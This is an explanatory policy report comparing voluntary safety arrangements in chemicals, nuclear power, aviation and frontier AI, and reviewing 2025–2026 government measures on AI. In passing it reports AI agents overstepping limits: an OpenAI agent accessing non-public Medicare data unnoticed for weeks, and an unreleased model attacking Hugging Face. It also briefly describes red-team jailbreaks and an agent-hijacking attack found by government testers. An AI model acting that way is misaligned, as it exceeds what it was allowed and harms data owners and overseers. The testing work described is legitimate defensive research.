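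A deeper disagreement concerns Anthropic's strategy. Amodei calls the company's effort to get rivals to copy its good practices a "Race to the Top". The strategy works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies that rivals copy the speed as well as the safety practices, and that even the best practices are inadequate. The pauses of 2026 don't settle the disagreement. Anthropic was able to pause because it was ahead, but it wouldn't have been ahead if it had developed its models more slowly.

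### Rivals outside a pact

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown, and xAI's Elon Musk doubts that research will slow. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, Meta or xAI could use the time to catch up. Each of the three would therefore gain less from keeping the agreement, like the two firms whose reward for joint care fell from 3 to 2.

How much this matters depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others, including Chinese developers, will struggle to catch up. If so, the leaders would lose little by delaying a few months. But a pact would also shrink their lead, and after a year of slower progress, the outsiders might be close enough that the members no longer wanted to wait.

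An American law could bind Meta and xAI, but it would have little power over Chinese developers without American customers. Amodei would deal with this partly by restricting exports of advanced chips and protecting models from theft, so that Chinese companies couldn't use a slowdown to overtake American ones. The Chinese government has little reason to accept restraint on those terms. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

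## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and pilots have cooperated on safety for decades, so there is much more evidence about them than about AI companies. The most important questions in each case are what happened to a member that wouldn't comply and whether that depended on the government.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. The American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but left companies to set their own targets,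 so a company could meet the duty to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices.

Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. If a member seemed slow, the association offered help. It could also revoke a company's membership, but in the code's first decade it expelled nobody for ignoring the code. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, since it often limits how far competitors can punish each other.

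In 2000, King and Lenox published the best-known test of the code, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They followed 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996, and added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones. To compare large plants with small ones, they estimated how much a plant of that size, making that type of product, would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below the estimate.

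Members improved no faster than non-members. In some tests they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from a respectable membership, and may then face less pressure to improve.

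The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing outside attention to companies that hadn't joined. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

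Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers instead of the firm responsible. But the companies share a reputation, which a trade association can protect by influencing public opinion, whereas a fishing village can't restore its fish stocks that way.

Later research is more mixed. A comparison of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, adjusted for the kind of firm that joins, found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than similar plants owned by non-members. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. With another statistical method, the effect was less than a quarter as large, though still worth an estimated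 $180 million a year.

Both findings could be right. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant, while routine pollution mostly harms other people, so members probably had more to gain from following the code on accidents than on pollution. AI developers likewise have more reason to prevent accidents that damage their own systems than misuse that harms strangers.

In 2002 an industry representative answered the criticism of Responsible Care by pointing to a modernised management system and a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 Responsible Care required every member to be certified by an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions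 at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

These results cast doubt on whether auditors can fix a weak scheme, though Andrew King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the more successful schemes often use third parties to check compliance. One likely explanation for the results is that the auditors certified a company's management system, so a plant could pass without getting any cleaner. AI companies have agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord, and those audits could have the same problem if they check only that internal controls exist.

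A member that ignored Responsible Care therefore lost very little. The Environmental Protection Agency could punish it for breaking pollution law, but it could do the same to a company that had never joined. King and Lenox's evidence also depended on the government, because federal law has required plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

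### Nuclear power: private inspectors and a public regulator

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up its own safety organisation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Every American company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it. INPO works roughly as follows:

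1. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends around two weeks at a plant, watching the crews work and reading the records.
2. INPO discusses the problems with the plant's managers and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.
3. The chief executives learn the ratings at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the heads of all the others.
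4. The industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

INPO doesn't publish the ratings, which makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can read INPO's reports, inspects plants itself, and can fine them or shut them down. Like FINRA, INPO is backed by a public regulator, although no statute requires utilities to join INPO.

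In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees gives a detailed history of INPO and considers it a surprising success. The title refers to utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could finish the whole industry. King and Lenox report that Rees also noted several advantages nuclear utilities had over chemical companies. There were fewer of them, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a company for ignoring INPO.

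INPO dealt with a company like that at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 after a series of errors by reactor operators, and complained of their "generally complacent attitude". The NRC still had to close the plant later, even though INPO's president had also warned the company's chairman more than a year before the closure, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by Three Mile Island Alert, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety.

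On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric Company to stop running both reactors after investigators confirmed that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). The reactors stayed shut for about two years.

INPO did not fully back the criticism of Peach Bottom until after the shutdown. On 11 January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, wrote to Philadelphia Electric about "serious performance problems" at the plant. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC with a note saying that it raised no new substantive issues (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later. Three Mile Island Alert (2019) quotes INPO as calling Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Later in 1988 the company received the largest civil penalty ever imposed on a utility, according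 to a letter from the NRC to a state official (NRC, 1988).

So INPO could help force out an executive, but only the NRC could stop the reactors. By 2000 the NRC had twice been shown INPO's assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases it ordered a shutdown.

It is harder to say how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Rees's favourable judgement relies on a close study of how INPO worked, whereas the evidence on Responsible Care comes from comparing members with other firms.

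After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, a presidential commission considered copying INPO for offshore drilling. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that inspectors' evaluations might go to insurers and regulators. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body in addition to strong federal regulation. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's final report, concluded that reducing the risk of accidents enough would require both effective government oversight and a change in how companies treated safety.

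BP, which operated the well, had said in 2009 that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. Yet an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005. Investigators found that BP's managers measured and rewarded the prevention of ordinary workplace injuries, and gave too little attention to the failures that cause explosions. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by counting how often its chatbot refuses harmful questions while neglecting the security of its unreleased models.

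### Aviation: why pilots report their own mistakes

A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, 46% of crew members surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. American aviation had confronted this fear in the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach a few weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

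The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

A pilot's report to NASA includes a strip with their name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call the pilot with questions. They then send back the strip as proof that the pilot filed the report, keep no record of the name, and add the anonymous report to a public database. If the report describes an urgent danger, they also alert the FAA and others who can fix it.

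Secrecy is only part of the appeal, because the FAA may hear about a mistake from someone else. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA also goes further. If it learns of a violation independently, it can record the violation but won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
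- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the past five years
- the pilot can prove they sent NASA a report within ten days.

Pilots aren't punished for not using this system, but a pilot who breaks a rule and doesn't report it faces the full penalty if the FAA finds out. The protection pilots get by reporting is valuable only because the FAA can punish them, so the system depends on state power even though NASA uses none. A voluntary scheme for reporting AI incidents would have less to offer until there was a comparable penalty to waive. Companies could still promise not to dismiss employees who report near misses, which would remove one obstacle to reporting without a new law.

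The reports can't show how common a problem is, since pilots choose whether to send them. They are most useful for finding dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

### Asilomar: a pause that scientists organised themselves

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Some could have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and others would have inserted DNA from animal viruses. No law prohibited this research, but there is no known case of anyone breaking the pause.

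About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with precautions that depended on the danger. Riskier experiments would require stronger physical barriers and bacteria that couldn't easily survive outside the laboratory. The scientists continued to advise against the most dangerous experiments.

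A scientist who ignored the pause would have risked their reputation and perhaps their chances of publication. The government also had influence, because many American laboratories depended on money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Berg's letter had asked NIH to write guidelines, which the agency issued in June 1976, 16 months after the conference. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants. In February 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed a law regulating the research.

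Restraint was easier because the field was small, the pause lasted only about seven months, and nobody had a product to sell. Scientists also had to publish their experiments to get credit, so secret work had little value. By 1977 laboratories were racing to copy the insulin gene, which was worth a lot of money. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a type of DNA carrier that NIH hadn't yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified carrier.

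In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, as in Berg's, researchers warned about their own field and asked for government help. But Berg and his colleagues ran laboratories and could stop their own experiments, while most of the AI employees who signed can't stop their companies' training runs. Asilomar is also weak evidence about how scientists would handle a danger that turned out to be real, because the risks of the postponed experiments proved smaller than many had feared, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years.

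### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested more directly how law affects voluntary promises. They used data from American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to examine which of the facilities that committed to regulating themselves then improved their compliance.

Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep commitments they had made without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

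Surveillance helped but threats didn't, perhaps because companies make promises for different reasons. A company that makes a promise under threat may mainly want to satisfy the regulator, while one that volunteers may already intend to change. If so, a threat makes the promise a less reliable sign of what the company will do, without necessarily making the company behave worse. Close inspection helps in either case because the company knows someone will notice if it does nothing. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace conventional enforcement.

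These findings suggest some caution about the commitments AI companies made in September 2026. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators while it was handling the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, and the White House accord came while Congress was debating binding law. Neither commitment came with regular government inspections. However, the facilities in the study faced familiar pollution rules, and companies may behave differently when the rules for their industry don't exist yet.

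### How frontier AI compares

The table describes each case in the period when its voluntary arrangements faced their main test. The figures for laboratories and AI developers are rough.

| Case | Number of firms | Shared reputation | Visibility of breaches | Sanction | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | 130–160 members among about 1,500 firms | Strong | High for emissions, because of federal reporting; low for management | Expulsion, never used | Enforced pollution law but not the code |
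| INPO, 1980s | About 50 utilities | Very strong | High for inspectors, low for the public | Pressure from chief executives; higher premiums | NRC could fine or shut a plant |
| Aviation reporting, since 1976 | Many airlines and hundreds of thousands of pilots | Strong | Often low unless the crew speaks up | Loss of protection from FAA penalties | FAA could suspend a licence |
| Asilomar pause, 1974–75 | Perhaps a few hundred laboratories | Fairly strong | Mostly through publication | Damage to reputation | NIH controlled grants but had no rule yet |
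| Frontier AI, 2026 | About a dozen developers, six in the Frontier Model Forum | Fairly strong and growing | Low, especially for unreleased models | Bad publicity; no known penalty from an industry body | Some binding laws, but no US regulator like the NRC |

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that it has few companies and they can damage each other's reputations. In the other columns it is closer to Responsible Care, except that Americans had better public data on chemical emissions than they have on what happens inside AI companies. SAFA could move the industry closer to INPO if it sent inspectors into every member company and if insurers or large customers acted on the inspectors' ratings. But it would still have no regulator like the NRC to turn to when a member refused to change.

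This comparison may be too optimistic about AI, because the technology changes quickly. A reactor can run for 40 years with much the same design, so INPO's inspectors can return after two years and see whether a problem has improved. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in that period. Nguyen and colleagues also note that evaluators usually get access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, which makes it harder to follow a company's progress.

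The nuclear utilities also had less to lose by helping each other. Most had a local monopoly and charged prices set by state regulators, so a utility in Ohio didn't lose customers when one in Georgia ran its reactors better. The utilities had little reason to jointly hold back a safety improvement, which the government accused the car makers of doing in 1969. AI developers, by contrast, compete directly for customers.

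AI could also do better than these industries. Agents often leave a detailed written record of what they did, so investigators can reconstruct an incident more fully than they could from an operator's memory. A developer can also run a model through the same dangerous situation thousands of times in simulation, which nobody can do with a real reactor and its crew. Outsiders would still need access to both the records and the model.

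Foreign competition is the most serious difference between nuclear power and AI. An American utility that shut down a reactor for repairs couldn't lose customers to a Chinese one, but a Chinese AI developer could gain on an American one that paused. International cooperation may still be possible. Nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and its members still review each other's plants. But they could do so without giving up a lead, whereas the American and Chinese governments both consider leadership in AI a source of national power.

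## What governments have added and where they have fallen short

No American agency can shut down an AI developer the way the NRC can shut down a reactor. But since 2023 governments have tested models, signed agreements with developers and passed several laws, so there is some evidence about what each kind of involvement adds.

### Testing by consent

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in early 2025. In August 2024 its American counterpart, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Scientists at both institutes run their own tests, tell the developer what they found and publish some of the results, but a developer faces no penalty if it stops cooperating.

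The institutes have found problems that developers missed. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser and other software on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's account that September, CAISI found two new security flaws. OpenAI had thought its other protections would stop attackers from using them. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

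AISI has had similar success with jailbreaks. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release about an Australian study, cites an AISI evaluation that found several ways around GPT-5's built-in refusals. In December 2025, AISI also reported that its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in a model released six months later. Safeguards had clearly become harder to break, but a comparison of two models can't show how much AISI's testing contributed.

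AISI couldn't compel Anthropic to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing in September 2026. Fladgate reports that a parliamentary committee on human rights recommended putting AISI on a statutory footing that month. A statute would make the institute harder to abolish, but AISI would still need developers' consent to test their models unless Parliament also gave it a right to do so.

### The June 2026 executive order

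On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It provided for companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models in the 30 days before release, and for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could exchange information about AI and cybersecurity. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order's approach as working with companies to protect computer systems and keep American technology from being stolen.

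An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. According to PPC Land (2026), which cites the consultant Craig McDonogh, Trump put off signing that version after objections from the industry and from his former adviser David Sacks. Thirty days may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves much less time to design new ones for unexpected abilities.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). But later that month, the administration used its export-control powers to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models. Cooperating with a voluntary review evidently didn't protect a company from sudden mandatory restrictions. The freeze worried governments elsewhere. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told SecurityWeek that Europe and Canada could be "extremely vulnerable" if they lost access to advanced models.

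It is difficult to tell what the order itself achieved, because CAISI was already testing models under its own agreements.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection that each company should have:

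1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator that checks them from outside.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The controls must cover training as well as deployment, so they apply to unreleased models like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

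On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance, which is a weaker promise.

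Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the government hasn't appointed a common auditor or required a single method of testing. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would have kept their promise. No reported term requires companies to publish the results.

Breaking the accord carries no penalty, and Trump described it as "morally binding". A company that falsely claimed to comply could still face legal trouble under existing American laws against deceiving customers or investors, but the risk is small for a company that says little about its audits.

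The accord's main achievement so far may be that Meta signed it. Mark Zuckerberg, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, called the accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal. The first deadline had not passed by early December, so it is too early to say whether anything has changed inside the companies.

### The Paris Call

Reports of the Paris Call for AI safety and security disagree about how many companies signed it. Executives from seven companies attended the meeting President Macron convened on 9 November, in person or by video, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a French government statement. Libnanews (2026) also counts seven participants and mentions their signature, so readers could easily mistake the attendees for the full list of signatories.

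Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces the Canadian prime minister's office's list of the ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway also signed, as did four research and civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

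BetaKit notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. xAI and Nvidia aren't on the list either. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but aren't listed as signatories. The US treasury secretary also attended, so the Americans were willing to talk.

Under the Call, developers are to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and have a way to shut them down. Governments, developers and researchers will work on a common evaluation method and publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. The promise to publish is fairly easy to check, because anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and which companies' results are missing.

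Governments have also promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders. Companies couldn't settle liability among themselves, because the victims wouldn't be party to their agreement.

The Call has no penalties or compulsory deadlines, and Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* notes that no international authority could order a developer to suspend a model. Developers still control the shutdown mechanisms. The Call had no known effect on any company's conduct by early December, but it was less than a month old.

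### Europe's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that put general-purpose models on the European market to document them, share information with businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties don't apply to open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which normally means those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test their models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

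A Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere took part. The experts published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025. They completed the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

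Developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The companies probably did have more influence than most participants, but independent experts wrote the text, and the Commission and the member states had to find it adequate. Neither protection applies to the standards that SAFA's founders plan to write.

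A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to publish a summary of its safety framework and examine its models for four main dangers: weapons that could cause mass casualties, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. It gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It should also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when it can't find qualified ones.

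By the start of August 2025, 26 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, take a model off the European market and impose fines. By early December it was not known to have fined any developer under these rules. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so this doesn't show that enforcement has failed, but it is still unclear how the Commission will treat a developer that disputes its judgement about risk.

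### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The table compares them with the European rules for models with systemic risk.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duties fall on | Developers of models trained with over 10^25 operations | Developers using over 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | As in California |
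| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Enforced by | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

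Europe could fine a company with annual revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. California's fine would hardly matter to such a company, though a public lawsuit might.

SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's risks and intended uses. It must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who warn about such risks. But the state doesn't approve the framework, and SB 53 gives it no power to block a release. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

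New York legislators first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the penalties and dropped the ban. The changes made the law much more like California's, though New York kept a shorter reporting deadline.

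Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. California is already reconsidering its own law, SB 53. On 18 September, less than nine months after the law took effect, Governor Gavin Newsom gave an expert group two months to recommend ways to strengthen it, according to Fladgate. He also wanted progress on a "kill switch" for rogue models. After that summer's incidents, he evidently thought disclosure wasn't enough.

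### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia had no law requiring AI companies to report their agents' misconduct when an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into non-public statistics held by Medicare. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agent gained access on 18 June, but OpenAI did not discover this until August and did not tell the government until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

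The direct harm was minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the statistics it took have since become public. However, iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the incident also affected other federal and state data repositories. The problem lay in old government systems as well as in OpenAI's agent, and the Home Affairs department has ordered a government-wide check for similar weaknesses by March 2027.

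The warning was also handled badly. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's wasn't. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly machine-written compilation of news reports, says that OpenAI sent its report to a public email inbox, and that the agency responsible for Medicare payments then took four days to investigate and inform Australia's cyber intelligence agency. The source warrants some caution, but Charlton's complaint is consistent with the use of a public inbox.

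OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* says it is unclear whether the breach was illegal. Police didn't investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In October OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches was currently voluntary. Both said they would welcome a law requiring it, The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports.

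The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its Rapid Review on 10 November. They include considering compulsory reporting, with deadlines, when AI systems misbehave or AI agents cause cyber incidents. The review also suggested a criminal offence that would apply when a company's model causes harm the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Other recommendations concern the government's own cybersecurity. The government hasn't published the full review, so outsiders can't judge how well the evidence supports the recommendations.

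Australia plans to put six duties into law, which Piper Alderman lists. Frontier AI companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish safety frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

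The planned regulator would enforce these duties, with technical expertise from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government hasn't decided which companies count as frontier developers, how fast they must report or how large the penalties will be. It expects to introduce a bill in 2027.

An Australian parliamentary committee has since made more detailed proposals. Its final report makes 46 recommendations, including giving evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Companies that train their models abroad could meet this requirement through AI safety institutes in other countries. Australia could then avoid repeating every test, but it would depend on those institutes getting access.

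### What a duty to report would have changed

OpenAI told the government about the breach 84 days after the agent got in. It took between 44 and 74 days to discover the breach, which it did in August, and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. A 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report the breach by 3 September at the latest, or by 4 August if it had discovered the breach on 1 August. A 15-day deadline might have made no difference, because OpenAI would have met it by reporting on 10 September if it had discovered the breach on or after 26 August.

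So a reporting duty would have addressed only the smaller part of the delay, whichever day in August OpenAI made the discovery. To shorten the rest, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents well enough to notice what the agents are doing. Australia's proposed duty to maintain security controls could require this if the regulator defines it clearly.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither is known to have happened in the Medicare case, so California's law probably wouldn't have required a report. The EU's definition also centres on serious harm, and its duties apply to models on the market, but UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*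 describes the models involved in the Australian incidents as experimental and in training. The Rapid Review's broader category, misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, would fit the Medicare breach much better.

An earlier report could have let officials check their other systems sooner. It might also have reached them before Defence Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman in early September to discuss working together. If OpenAI had noticed the breach in June, it would have had a warning several weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, though it might not have acted on that warning.

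The Australian committee wants to encourage full reports by stopping regulators from using information in compulsory reports to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently. American pilots already get similar protection. But such protection could make prosecution harder if the report contained the best evidence. The government has agreed to explore this kind of protection but hasn't said whether the bill will include it.

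### Reversals and delays

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to tell the federal government about very large training runs and their safety test results. Trump revoked it, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. PPC Land describes Trump's June 2026 order as reviving the same basic idea 17 months after he abolished it. Biden's order relied on a law that let the government demand information, but access to models is voluntary under the new order.

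A developer that built its safety procedures around Biden's order no longer has a legal duty to follow them, and might doubt that any new federal requirement will last. Congress hasn't provided more stability, since the federal AI bills are still pending. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which makes the future of SB 53 and the RAISE Act less certain.

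European law is more stable, but the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. The separate duties for frontier models still apply, but companies may now expect to get more time if they complain enough.

The staff shortage is harder to fix by law. Experts have called for more money and people for Australia's AI Safety Institute and new Office of AI, according to The Straits Times. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the government's testing plans, "Where are those people in the plan?"

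### Governments as customers and investors

Governments also want AI for themselves. Long (2025) reports in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* that 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met White House officials in December 2025 to discuss Trump's order for science agencies to adopt AI. Britain began the first competitions under a £100 million AI procurement scheme in the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Australia is encouraging companies to train models there, partly because it thinks this would give it more "access and influence".

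Some governments have financial ties to the developers they want to restrain. France's public investment bank has put money into Mistral, and Canada has promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing. Both companies signed the Paris Call alongside those governments. Each government will have a reason to protect the company it backs if a safety rule threatens that company's growth, though it may choose not to.

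A government customer can push a developer to loosen its restrictions. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company under such pressure might welcome independent courts and a regulator outside the administration's control.

Governments can also improve safety through the AI they buy. An agency can refuse to buy a model unless the developer submits it for testing, and it doesn't need a new law to do so. This would give CAISI or AISI more leverage than a voluntary agreement, if the agency cared more about the test results than about getting the model quickly.

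### When law relies on industry standards

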